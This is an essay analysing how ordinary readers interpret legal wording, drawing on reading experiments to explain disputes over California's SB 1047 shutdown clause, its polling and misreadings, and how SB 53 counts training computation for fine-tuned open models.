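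The question about qualifiers concerned a rule that "people may park cars, mopeds, and trucks on weekends" in a certain area. Participants chose between a paraphrase that applied the weekend limit to all three kinds of vehicle and one that applied it only to trucks. About 76 percent (95 percent confidence interval 70 to 82) chose the paraphrase that applied the limit to all three.

Tobia and colleagues also tried adding a comma before "on weekends" and replacing "trucks" with "food trucks" to make the last item less like the others. Neither change made a significant difference among lay readers. Across the four versions, between 73 and 76 percent took the whole-list reading.

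A group of 122 law students at two American schools then answered the questions about laws, before or during the first week of a course on legislation. They also rejected the last-antecedent canon, but they paid more attention to commas. In one of the two comparisons, the comma made a significant difference to how many applied "on weekends" to the whole list.

When the rule kept the same structure but nonsense words replaced the verb, the vehicles and the weekends, readers split about evenly. If the pattern of a list were enough to trigger the whole-list reading, it should have done so here too. With the real words, people seem to have relied on what they know about parking.

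Randall, a linguist, and Solan, a law professor, think the parking question was the wrong test. In *Legal Ambiguities*, Randall and Solan point out that "on weekends" can't describe a truck. It says when people may park, so it belongs to the verb, and the verb governs all three vehicles. On their account the sentence had only one possible reading, and the participants who chose it were not showing a preference for either canon. (This also helps to explain the nonsense result, since a reader can't tell whether an invented word is a time.)

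To get a fairer test, they ran three small experiments, also through Lucid, using sentences whose final phrase really could describe either one noun or several. For example, participants read "Athletes and photographers with their gear waited by the van" and answered "Who had their gear?" The table gives one example of each sentence type and the average results for that type.

| Example | Whole list | Last item only |
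|---|---|---|
| Athletes and photographers with their gear | 89% | 9% |
| Athletes and photographers with their cameras | 78% | 21% |
| Photographers and athletes with their cameras | 90% | 7% |
| May park cars, mopeds, and trucks with permit stickers | 76% | 19% |
| May park cars, mopeds, and trucks on weekends | 92% | 5% |

Readers use what they know about the world to interpret such sentences, but grammar limits its effect. Photographers are more likely than athletes to carry cameras, and when photographers were listed last, the share of answers that applied the phrase about cameras only to the last item more than doubled. The effect disappeared when photographers were listed first. English doesn't let such a phrase describe only the farther noun, and just 3 percent of answers broke that rule.

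The last two rows bear on the dispute with Tobia and colleagues. Readers almost all agreed on how to read "on weekends", but nearly a fifth of answers about "with permit stickers" went against the majority. Readers also took longer over sentences like the one with stickers (9.7 seconds against 8.6), which fits the idea that those sentences gave them a choice to make. The criticism therefore looks sound, but correcting for it hardly changes the conclusion that most people apply a trailing phrase to every item when it makes sense with all of them. Lists of two and three items gave nearly identical results.

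The weakness of these experiments is that they kept only careful readers, who are not typical of the public that reads about a bill on a phone. Randall and Solan required participants to answer all twelve trick questions correctly, which excluded between 44 and 57 percent of recruits and left 63, 53 and 57 people. One question asked what Mary was dusting in "While Mary was dusting the clock started to chime", which can't be determined from the sentence. Tobia and colleagues used a less selective sample, and about a quarter of participants chose a meaning for "on weekends" that, if Randall and Solan are right, the sentence doesn't have.

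Sentence structure can also rule out the whole-list reading. Randall and Solan discuss a 1975 California case in which a school board tried to dismiss a teacher, Theodor Judge, after his felony conviction for growing a marijuana plant at home. The law allowed dismissal for "conviction of a felony or of any crime involving moral turpitude". The court applied "involving moral turpitude" to felonies too, decided that growing the plant did not involve it, and let Judge keep his job. Randall and Solan think the court misread the sentence, because the repeated "of" separates "a felony" from the phrase that follows. They argue this from grammar and did not test the sentence on readers. But if a repeated "of" can confine a qualifier to the last item, separate numbered lines probably can too.

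### When the subject outweighs the grammar

Chen (2025), in *Do Linguistic Canons Matter?*, tested a phrase with more emotional content than parking rules. The phrase, which divided the Supreme Court in *Lockhart*, was "aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, or abusive sexual conduct involving a minor". Of about 1,500 American adults, again from Lucid, half read that the phrase came from a federal law imposing a harsher sentence on people with earlier convictions, and half read that university researchers were using it to count cases. Chen asked both groups whether the phrase covered sexual abuse that did not involve a minor.

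People were far more likely to answer yes about the sentencing law than about the count, although the words were the same. A yes matched the last-item reading, which meant a tougher punishment under the sentencing law. The most likely explanation is that many people think someone who has abused an adult also deserves the harsher sentence, and read the law accordingly. The experiment can't confirm this, because the two settings differed in several ways. Still, the result is awkward for Justice Kagan, who was confident that ordinary readers would apply the phrase to the whole list.

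Chen mainly tested whether explaining a canon changes how people read a sentence. Some participants got no guidance, some were told to give the words their ordinary meaning, and some got that instruction plus a plain explanation of the last-antecedent canon. The explanation made no detectable difference. In the four comparisons, the share answering yes rose or fell by 1 to 4 percentage points, which chance could easily explain.

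The explanation may not have taught the canon well. It used Scalia's example of the parents who forbid a party, which most of Kimble's colleagues had found ambiguous, and it added that the rule often depends on context. Chen also tested only one sentence for this canon. But explaining a second canon, that naming some things implies leaving out the rest, did shift answers in several comparisons, so participants were at least reading the instructions.

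In a dispute like the one over SB 1047, one side's natural reply is that a court would never read the sentence that way. Chen's result suggests that this reply won't change what the words seem to mean to the person hearing it, though it could change what that person expects to happen. A developer who fears a lawsuit cares mostly about how a judge will read the sentence, but Chen asked only about ordinary meaning.

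Strong views about a law may affect how people read it, though perhaps less than one would expect. Chen cites a 2013 study by Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani, who found that policy preferences had little or no effect when people were asked which reading an ordinary reader would think best fits the text. Asking both sides of an argument about a bill how a stranger would read it may therefore get fairer answers, even from people who hate the bill.

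People are bad at judging how strangers will read a text. Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008), in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, found that people, including judges, overestimate how many others share their reading of a disputed contract term. In Chen's experiment, participants' guesses about what others would say also followed much the same pattern as their own answers.

People also feel sure of their readings. Tobia and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. No question in any setting averaged below 5, even when participants were almost evenly split on the answer, and the average for questions about laws was 8.3. In a public argument, two people who are this confident in different readings of a sentence are each likely to conclude that the other is lying.

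Lawyers and laypeople may read legal text more similarly than either group supposes. Chen cites an article by Eric Martínez, due out in 2026, which reports that the two groups tend to agree on the ordinary meaning of legal text even where canons of interpretation support opposite results.

### "And", "or" and things the list leaves out

The meaning of a list depends on its connecting words, and readers don't all understand those words the same way. Tobia and colleagues asked what a law means when it describes "property and buildings" and when it describes "property or buildings". Each question offered three answers, so random guessing would have given each answer about 33 percent of responses.

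| Word | Standard legal meaning | Lay readers who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| "and" | Both | 65% |
| "or" | Either one, or both | 38% |

A third of lay readers did not take "and" to mean both, and most did not give "or" its standard legal meaning. Many thought "or" meant both, and many thought it meant one but not the other. Law students chose the legal meaning of "or" more often than chance, but unlike the lay readers, they did not take "and" to mean both. These mistakes are understandable, since even the Supreme Court had to decide in *Pulsifer* how "and" worked in a list of three conditions.

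The test phrases had almost no context, and a full sentence would usually make the meaning of "and" or "or" clearer. The result is still evidence against the common idea that these words are easy to understand in a statute.

Readers also extend a rule to things it doesn't mention. Tobia and colleagues asked people about a rule that nobody may enter restaurants "with dogs or cats" and a man who walks in with a pet rabbit. When the rule was a restaurant chain's own, only 36 percent thought it didn't cover the rabbit, compared with 52 percent when it was a law. The law students read the rule more literally and tended to say the rabbit was allowed.

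Chen found something similar when a law imposed a duty. The imaginary law required makers of animal feed to state on their labels "the ingredients from which the feed is made". Without any guidance, 65 percent of readers said the label also had to give the percentage of each ingredient, although the law didn't mention percentages. The share was still 56 percent among people who had read an explanation of the canon against adding to a law's text, and 52 percent among those told only to use the words' ordinary meaning.

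Reading a rule by its purpose doesn't seem careless to me, since people are usually right to do it. A restaurant sign banning dogs and cats is presumably about hygiene, so it makes sense to apply it to rabbits, which also shed. But the habit depends on guessing the purpose correctly. Readers who think an AI bill is meant to stop dangerous models from spreading will fill its gaps with duties to prevent that.

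The same habit can lead people to read a rule more narrowly than its literal wording. In the experiment by Tobia and colleagues, most participants took "any law enforcement officer" in a law to mean only officers in the country that passed it. Ordinary readers assume such a limit from the start, while courts tend to begin with the literal scope of "any" and look for a reason to narrow it.

Lawyers normally read "include" as introducing examples, so a definition saying "motor vehicle" shall "include" four kinds of vehicle leaves room for others. In one study, only 46 percent of lay readers took it that way, and the rest thought the four kinds were the complete list. When a drafter uses "includes" to keep a definition open, about half the public will therefore misread the examples as a complete list.

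### Definitions inside sentences

The parking rule is a dozen words long, and real statutes are harder to read. *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2022) compared contracts with other kinds of English, including newspaper articles, film scripts and academic papers. The contracts had far more rare words, passive verbs, odd capital letters and clauses inserted in the middle of other clauses.

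A center-embedded clause sits in the middle of another clause and separates parts that belong together, as in "The model that the company that the state fined trained is unsafe". When readers reach "trained", they have to remember who was doing what. Contracts often embed definitions this way. MIT's account of the research includes an example about severance pay, and the rewritten version moves the definition of "Total Payments" into its own sentence.

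In the accompanying experiments, 184 people read passages with and without these features and answered questions about them. They understood and remembered less of the passages written in the legal style, and experienced readers had the same trouble. Embedded clauses hurt recall more than the other features. *What did I sign?*, an experiment by the same group with 108 people, had similar results. Martínez and his colleagues concluded in the 2022 paper that the writing causes more of the difficulty than the legal ideas do.

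In a 2023 study, lawyers also had more difficulty with the legal style than with plain versions, and according to MIT they preferred the plain versions however the researchers put the question. Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don't Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* attributes the style's survival to convenience and tradition, since contract lawyers mostly copy from old templates. SB 1047's drafters did something similar when they took a definition written for AI systems and attached it to the word "model".

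A later study suggests that copying only partly explains legal style. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024), in *Even laypeople use legalese*, analyzed 59 million words and found that laws, like contracts, have far more complex sentence structures than ordinary English. They then asked 286 people to write legal texts. Participants wrote more convoluted prose for official laws than for unofficial texts about equally complicated matters, whether they wrote in one go or in stages. The researchers compare legal style to a magic spell, whose strange wording signals that it has power.

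As this research recommends, SB 1047 kept its definitions separate from its duties. But the definitions referred to one another, so a reader who looked up "covered model derivative" also had to look up "fine-tuning" and then return. The experiments tested memory and understanding of short passages, and none measured how moving between defined terms affects readers. Still, a reader who forgets what "covered model" means halfway through a definition has probably reached the same limit on working memory.

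They also measured difficulty, which is different from misreading. A person who can't follow a clause may give up, ask a lawyer or trust a summary. Only some will misunderstand it and repeat the mistake.

### What this predicts for SB 1047

Nobody in these experiments read an AI bill. The predictions below are extrapolations, some of them rather long ones.

| Wording in SB 1047 | Closest experiment | Prediction |
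|---|---|---|
| Duty to secure "the covered model and all covered model derivatives controlled by the developer" | Athletes and photographers with their gear | Most readers apply "controlled" to both |
| June shutdown list, with "controlled by a developer" inside the last of three numbered items | None close | Readers split, with their idea of the bill's purpose deciding many answers |
| Spring shutdown duty, covering devices held by "a person" | "Any law enforcement officer" | Some readers add a limit that the text lacks |
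| Fine-tuning "not exceeding" an amount, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million | None close | No prediction |

The first row has the strongest support. The two nouns are next to each other and the phrase makes sense with each. In experiments with such sentences, people applied the phrase to the whole list between 76 and 90 percent of the time. The figure might be lower here because a company more obviously controls its original model than a modified copy, so the limit seems more necessary for the copies, much as the cameras fitted the photographers. Most readers would still apply it to both.

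Applying the modifier to every item in the list favors the developer. Applying it only to the last item, as the last-antecedent canon supports, produces the kill-switch reading that alarmed people who release open models. Ordinary readers' default, where it applies, is the first reading, so anyone who blames the fear on the trailing modifier has to explain why the public would have read this one against its usual habit.

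The June shutdown list offers one explanation. Its items were numbered but not quite parallel, since the first was an activity and the other two were things. If numbering works as Randall and Solan think the repeated "of" does, a careful reader would apply the phrase about control only to the item it appeared in and conclude that it did not limit a covered model. A less careful reader would go by what they took to be the bill's purpose, which was to make companies responsible for their own machines if they saw it as a reasonable safety law, or for everyone's if they saw it as an attack on open models. Chen's sentencing example suggests that both kinds of reader might feel they were only reading the words.

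If readers can't agree on "or", they may not agree on the "any" in front of the June list either. Nobody has tested that.

The experiments can't show how people with something at stake read these sentences. The participants had no models to release or company to protect, and they spent about ten seconds on each sentence. The people who argued about SB 1047 included engineers, investors and lawyers, and some of them spent days on the text. Most of the experiments also made participants choose one meaning. Tobia and colleagues offered paraphrases but no way to say that the sentence could mean either, so many of the 76 percent who chose one paraphrase may have seen both meanings. All three experiments on qualifiers used the same survey company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the samples had been independent.

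### A test on the bill itself

A fairly cheap experiment could replace most of this extrapolation. Show each participant one version of the shutdown definition: the June list, the August list (which put "controlled by a developer" on the covered model as well), or the June list rewritten as one running sentence. Then ask about a case:

> A company publishes its AI model for anyone to download, and a student runs a copy at home. Must the company be able to shut down the student's copy?

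Participants should choose among "yes", "no" and "the text could mean either", then estimate how many of 100 other people would give the same answer. They should be asked what they think of regulating AI only after that, so that the question doesn't influence how they read the text.

Half the participants should get the same three versions, with the same grammar, about a subject on which few people have opinions. For example, a bicycle maker must be able to lock its bicycles and all modified versions "controlled by the maker", and the student has bought a bicycle secondhand.

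Three versions and two subjects make six groups. With about 390 people in each, the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 45 percent and 55 percent. That comes to about 2,300 people, roughly half as many as Tobia and colleagues recruited. A separate sample of people who publish or fine-tune open models would also be worthwhile, because they were the most worried about the bill and because programmers, who regularly work with nested lists, may read a numbered list more literally than other people do.

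If readers often answer "yes" to the June list and rarely to the August list, for bicycles as well as for AI, then the wording caused the misreading. If the bicycle readers change their answers but the AI readers still say "yes" to the August list, which states the control limit explicitly, then they are basing their answer on something other than the sentence.

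## Did the wording cause the misreading?

No one has tested experimentally whether the wording caused the misreading. The 2024 debate over SB 1047 is a rough substitute, because the Legislature kept amending the bill while people argued about it. If the wording was the cause, the claim that the bill would end open models should have spread while the text allowed that reading and faded after the Legislature fixed the text in August. Ambiguous clauses should also have attracted more false claims than unambiguous ones.

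### Claims about open models, by date

These are prominent claims that the bill would ban or cripple open models, with the reason each person gave:

- February, the week Wiener introduced the bill. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* that it would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". Ball argued mainly from the hazard rules. A developer had to rule out dangerous capabilities before training, or else prevent anyone from building a harmful version, and nobody can promise that about a model strangers can retrain.
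- April 29. Howard (2024), in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, complained of a broad definition, liability for misuse, and a list of burdens that included "mandatory shutdowns".
- June. Y Combinator's letter, with more than 140 companies as signatories, attacked the kill switch as a possible "de facto ban on open-source AI development", according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*.
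- July 12. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, posted that the bill "would essentially kill open source AI". The post, which Fortune (2024) reproduced, named no clause.
- August 2. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that the shutdown duty applied to every covered model, whether or not the developer controlled it.
- August 6. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, predicted in *California’s well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem* (2024), an article for Fortune, that the kill switch would "devastate the open-source community".
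- August 7. Lofgren wrote that nobody would build a product on an AI system "if the developer could pull the plug at any time".
- August 23, four days after the corrected text came out. Brooks still thought the bill might suppress open releases, but blamed the duty to prevent misuse.
- September, with the bill on the governor's desk. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that open-source companies could not ensure an "off switch" worked.
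- After the veto. Andrew Ng wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that open source had come closer to "taking a major blow" than many people realized.

The claim is older than the clause that people usually blame for it. In February the shutdown wording already covered strangers' devices on its natural reading, so Ball could have used it, but he quoted the duty only in passing. Wiener answered a worry about the shutdown duty in his open letter of May 20, so somebody had raised it by then, and it became a leading argument in June. Unclear drafting did help Ball's case elsewhere. The first definition of "covered model" included a paragraph about models of "similar general capability" without specifying similar to what, and Ball feared that it might take in every general-purpose model.

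On June 5 the drafters added the exception for models under standard public licences. Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter of the bill and author of the newsletter thezvi, wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that any remaining worry about open weights was "pure Obvious Nonsense". Two weeks later the Assembly committee's rewrite dropped the exception and left "a covered model" without any limit. On July 1, with the rewrite in print, Wiener told Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz that recent amendments had made the point "crystal clear". The early June version was clearer about open releases than the one he was defending.

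The kill-switch argument therefore peaked from late June to mid-August, when the text could in fact be read two ways. This is the best evidence that the wording mattered.

Li's article is the most famous example, and people often misdescribe it. Brookings reports her as arguing that developers can't control models they have released. Her article actually argued that programmers would hesitate if they feared that "the programs they download and build on will be deleted". Lofgren made the same argument a day later, and the trade group NetChoice warned that competitors could shut down open-source developers' work. These concerns follow if the company that trained a model must be able to shut down every copy, including those on other programmers' machines, but not if the duty covers only copies the company controls. Li had adopted the same broad reading as Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers, and the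 grammar of the July text supported it.

The same article contains errors that ambiguous wording doesn't explain. Li treated the bill as covering any model that either used enough computing power or cost $100 million to train, but since June 5 the bill had required both for newly trained models. She also wrote that developers, including "budding coders", would have to predict every possible use of their models, which no version of the bill required.

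Supporters answered Li by describing what they wanted the text to mean. On August 11, Wiener wrote to Lofgren that the bill "is clear" that the duty ends once a model leaves the developer's possession, but the definition in the version then in print supported Li. On August 15, Bengio (2024) wrote in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, a Fortune article that Wiener's office helped to place, that the duty covered only models under the developers' control. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, was more careful, writing in an open letter to Li that this was how he understood the latest version.

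After the fix, critics mostly dropped the shutdown argument but still believed that the bill threatened open models. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asking Newsom for a veto, worried that open-source developers would find the requirements "perhaps impossible to comply with". A later letter from House Science Committee Democrats to the Speaker of the Assembly rested on the immaturity of safety science. Lemley was an exception, and even he acknowledged that the bill's authors had made changes to help open source. Critics had also believed that the bill threatened open models before they cited the shutdown clause as a reason.

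Critics had some grounds to worry about open source. As Brookings concedes, the bill could have made open release harder if a jury found it careless to publish a dangerous model without restrictions, and people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Critics could fairly predict from the bill's unambiguous text that it would discourage some open releases, but they exaggerated when they said it would kill open source.

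The test after the fix is weaker than it looks, though, because the Assembly voted nine days after the corrected text appeared. That left little time for the correction to reach people who had stopped reading the bill in June.

### Clear clauses, unclear clauses and another bill

Y Combinator's letter made two claims to the same audience under the same signatures, so they are easy to compare. It said the kill switch could amount to a ban, a reading that the unclear text arguably allowed. It also said developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, which was false because the law of perjury clearly ruled it out.

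The jail claim wasn't new either. In February, Ball had written that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony. But the clause could be read correctly. In a June 19 Q&A for founders, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) warned that "misrepresenting" a model's capabilities could send a developer to jail, which is roughly right.

The standard of certainty shows the same pattern. From June 5, the bill stated that reasonable assurance was less than certainty. Lovely's *Lies and deception* quotes Andreessen Horowitz as saying, after the bill included that sentence, that developers had to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for the listed harms. Brookings mentions a letter from the same period in which Caltech researchers called the required degree of confidence "virtually impossible".

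Three of the four misrepresentations that Brookings lists concern unambiguous passages. Brookings was looking for errors, so its list can't show how often people misread clear text in general. Many clear clauses caused no confusion. Lofgren opposed the bill but supported its whistleblower protections and its public computing cluster. People misread the clauses that threatened them with prison, lawsuits or the loss of a model they relied on. How alarming a clause is seems to predict misreading better than how clearly it is written.

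Wording did make a difference to careful readers. The text on perjury was clear, and although that didn't stop the slogan about jail, Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer had to concede Wiener's main point about perjury in his August letter. He conceded nothing on the shutdown clause and cited the definition.

New York's RAISE Act provides a limited test of whether wording was the cause. The bill, which the state's legislature passed in June 2025, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, nevertheless warned in public that its fines were a risk to smaller companies. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of its sponsors, replied that he had designed it not to apply to them. The worry about small companies raised over SB 1047 had come up again, even though this bill had a plain spending threshold. But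 a company that spends $100 million may still be small next to Google, and one exchange is weak evidence.

### What the polls described

Pollsters asked Californians about SB 1047 throughout the summer, and the answers depended heavily on how they summarized the bill. David Binder Research conducted its *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) for the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favors regulation, published the *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). In September, AIPI wrote a questionnaire with Ball, by then a well-known critic of the bill, and published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

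| Poll | Sample | What respondents read about the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May 18–22 | 800 | Makers of the most powerful AI must test it and add reasonable safeguards against catastrophe | 77% | Not given |
| AIPI, July 9 | 1,000 | Safety tests and liability for catastrophes, then arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August 9–12 | 1,005 | A new state agency, and fines of tens of millions of dollars for "small startup companies" that don't implement "orders from state bureaucrats" | 28% | 46% |
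| AIPI and Ball, September 13–14 | 1,018 | Safety plans, audits and a state board, then arguments from both sides, including harm to open source | 62% | 25% |

The Chamber's result came from the wording of its question, not from a temporary drop in support in August. AIPI's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* put support at 65 percent early that month, and The American Prospect reports 70 percent in another AIPI poll later in August. A spokeswoman defended the Chamber's question by saying it came directly from language in the bill, while Wiener said it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

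The spokeswoman was right about the fines, since 10 percent of $200 million in computing costs is $20 million, but wrong about who would pay them. The cost threshold had been in the bill for two months, and a "small startup" doesn't spend $200 million on computing.

AIPI's July question also mentioned the worry about small companies, and 59 percent still supported the bill. It presented the worry as something opponents believed and included an argument for the bill. The Chamber's question stated the worry as a fact and gave no argument in favor. We can't tell from the polls which of these two differences moved people, but together they produced a gap of more than 30 points in support.

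The July survey included a question on the shutdown duty, described as a requirement that developers be able to disable copies of a model in their own possession (the questionnaire has "position", presumably a typing error). 73 percent were in favor and 6 percent against. Nobody asked the same people about a switch that worked on everyone's copies, which would have been the useful comparison. None of the four questions in the table mentioned the $100 million threshold, so the answers don't show whether voters knew whom the bill covered.

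### What the misreadings changed

Legislators amended the bill in response to false claims. The August text replaced the perjury clause with the ordinary civil penalty for false statements to the government, and according to Brookings, misrepresentation probably helped to remove "reasonable assurance" as well. Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists the $10 million floor for fine-tuning and the words "controlled by the developer" among the changes that Wiener presented as responses to the open-source community. Adding those words fixed an actual fault, so the complaint about the kill switch improved the bill, whether or not the people making it had read the definition.

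Few people noticed a drawback of the June cost threshold. Mowshowitz pointed out that computing gets cheaper, so a test requiring both 10^26 operations and $100 million covers fewer models each year. He cited Clark's rough estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. At that price, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the effective threshold had already risen by about 40 percent, and each halving of the price would double it. Legislators had made the startup claim harder to believe by narrowing the bill.

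The amendment that weakened the bill most stopped the attorney general from suing over careless safety practices until harm had happened or was imminent. This change had nothing to do with misreading. Anthropic had asked for it on policy grounds, according to Brookings.

Newsom's veto message, which thezvi reproduces in full, doesn't mention open models, shutdown, perjury or startups. It correctly describes the bill's thresholds as based on cost and number of computations, and objects to using them. Its only debatable description is that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. Mowshowitz objected that the bill regulated whether a model was safe to release, not its functions. That is true, but a developer whose huge model only answered customers' emails would still have had all the duties, which was Newsom's complaint. By then the shutdown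 clause could be read only one way, so he could not have relied on a misreading of it.

Supporters doubted that the veto message gave Newsom's real reasons, since he had earlier worried about a "chilling effect" on the industry and was now faulting the bill for leaving smaller models out. If they were right, the misreadings could have reached him indirectly. Lovely reports in *With Newsom's veto, Big Tech beats democracy* that a letter from members of Congress and a statement by Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, prominently cited Li's article. Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom chose Li to lead the group that would propose new guardrails. This doesn't prove that the kill-switch claim changed his mind.

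### Other causes

Commercial interests clearly played a part. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had both invested in OpenAI, which opposed the bill, and both hired lobbyists, according to The American Prospect. The magazine also counted more than $2.7 million in career donations from AI companies, their investors and their employees to the three Silicon Valley members of Congress who led the August letter. Li's own startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million, and Lovely reports that Andreessen Horowitz was a backer. These interests explain the volume of the campaign and why the opposition continued after each correction, but they explain the particular errors less well. Ball was working at a think tank when he made the jail error in the bill's first week, and a company that only wanted to win had no reason to concede the perjury point in August.

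Outdated versions explain some claims about startups from before June. They don't explain Li's article very well, because the $100 million test entered the bill on June 5, so she or whoever briefed her had probably seen something later than that. (Wiener had mentioned the figure in May as an estimate of what the largest models cost, so this isn't certain.)

The best explanation for the claim's spread is that people read summaries instead of the bill. The day after Li's article appeared, CalChamber's *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation* passed it on to the state's businesses, and Heise's *Godmother of AI worries about Californian AI law* carried the kill-switch claim to readers in Germany. When one influential reader misreads an ambiguity, the mistake can spread to everyone who relies on that person's account. This also limited what the August amendment could fix,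 because it changed the bill but not the articles about it.

Distrust of regulators is harder to separate from the wording as a cause of misreading. Y Combinator's letter called the bill's vague terms "fodder for judges to interpret however they like", and Ball described models living "under the thumb of the State of California". Someone who expects officials to stretch a law will choose the harsher of two readings, and the experiments on readers suggest that this person will think they are only reading the text. If distrust is a cause, people should also misread plain text, as they did with perjury.

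The evidence that wording caused the general belief that SB 1047 would end open models is weak, because the belief came first and outlasted the fix. The evidence that the June wording strengthened the kill-switch version of that belief is moderately strong, because the kill-switch argument peaked while the gap was in the bill and the best lawyers on that side relied on the gap. Both judgments rest on a dozen or so prominent statements about one bill, in a summer when amendments, lobbying and votes overlapped. If the committee had applied "controlled by a developer" to both items in June, Li would probably have published a similar article, given what else she got wrong, but Andreessen Horowitz's letter would have lost its strongest section.

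## Are fine-tuned open models covered? SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Senator Wiener's earlier bill. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. It doesn't require developers to be able to shut down their models, so the 2024 argument about whose copies they must be able to stop doesn't arise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes the bill as "[m]uch narrower than its predecessor", since it mainly requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents.

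The other question from 2024 was whether fine-tuning an open model makes someone a regulated developer. SB 1047 eventually set a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning. SB 53 replaced that threshold with a sentence about how to count computation.

### How SB 53 counts computation

The definitions in California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) build on one another. A "frontier model" is a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

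Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model that includes the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risk, summarize its risk assessments, and send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of its models about every three months.

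The counting rule tells developers what goes into the 10^26. It has three parts:

- The total includes "computing for the original training run".
- It also includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good outputs.)
- A closing phrase limits the later work to what "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

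The rule is clearly meant to stop a company from avoiding the threshold by dividing its training into stages. If a company spends 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, which exceeds the 10^26 threshold.

The definition is unclear when one company trains the original model and another fine-tunes it, because it leaves open whose original training run counts. The closing phrase about a preceding model can't limit "original training run" under any canon of interpretation, since nobody applies an original training run to a preceding model. The sentence also refers to "the developer", which SB 53 doesn't define. The bill defines only "frontier developer", and that definition depends on the definition of "frontier model". The June 5 text of SB 1047 had almost the same problem.

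### A light fine-tune, worked through

Suppose company A trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. Company B then fine-tunes the model with 10^22 operations, one twenty-thousandth of the original computation. On the cumulative reading, A's training run counts toward making B a frontier developer, along with B's fine-tuning, while on the own-compute reading only the fine-tuning counts.

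| Reading | Operations counted for B | B has $400 million in revenue | B has $600 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 2.0001 × 10^26 | Frontier developer: short report and incident reports | Large frontier developer: all duties |
| Own-compute | 10^22 | No duties | No duties |

B's revenue matters only if the cumulative reading is right. That reading has no minimum either, so a fine-tune that cost a few dollars would have the same effect as B's. SB 1047's threshold for fine-tunes was 3,000 times the 10^22 operations B used.

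Curl used the example of Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, it "might technically qualify as a frontier developer", although its business is not advancing AI. Curl thought the statute seemed to require counting the computation used for both the original training and the fine-tuning. But he noted that Alibaba had not disclosed how much computation it used, so neither Airbnb nor a regulator would know whether the base model had crossed 10^26 operations.

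JD Supra's compliance guide *California SB 53* takes the same approach, telling companies to list every foundation model they have "trained, fine-tuned, or modified" and estimate the cumulative computation. The Carnegie Endowment also describes the computation count as pretraining plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but doesn't discuss what happens when two companies share the work.

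Curl's argument covers only the definition of a frontier model. The definition of a frontier *developer* also requires that "the person has used, or intends to use," enough computing power on the model to meet the threshold. B has used 10^22 operations, and A used the rest.

B has a frontier model but isn't a frontier developer. Similarly, someone who buys a taxi with 100,000 miles on the clock has a high-mileage car but hasn't driven those miles.

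A supporter of the cumulative reading could reply that the threshold's counting rule includes the original training run. That is a fair point about the model's total, but it doesn't make A's computation something B "has used". The rule against surplus words helps B only modestly. "Has used" adds very little on the cumulative reading, but "intends to use" has a purpose on either reading because it covers a company that is halfway through a training run.

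Other parts of SB 53 favor B more clearly. In its findings, the Legislature says it wants to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The law also directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates so that "frontier developer" applies to developers "who are themselves at the frontier". That instruction would make little sense if lawmakers thought everyone who adjusts a frontier model was already at the frontier. The staff analysis describes the main targets as companies that "harness an extraordinarily high amount of compute power".

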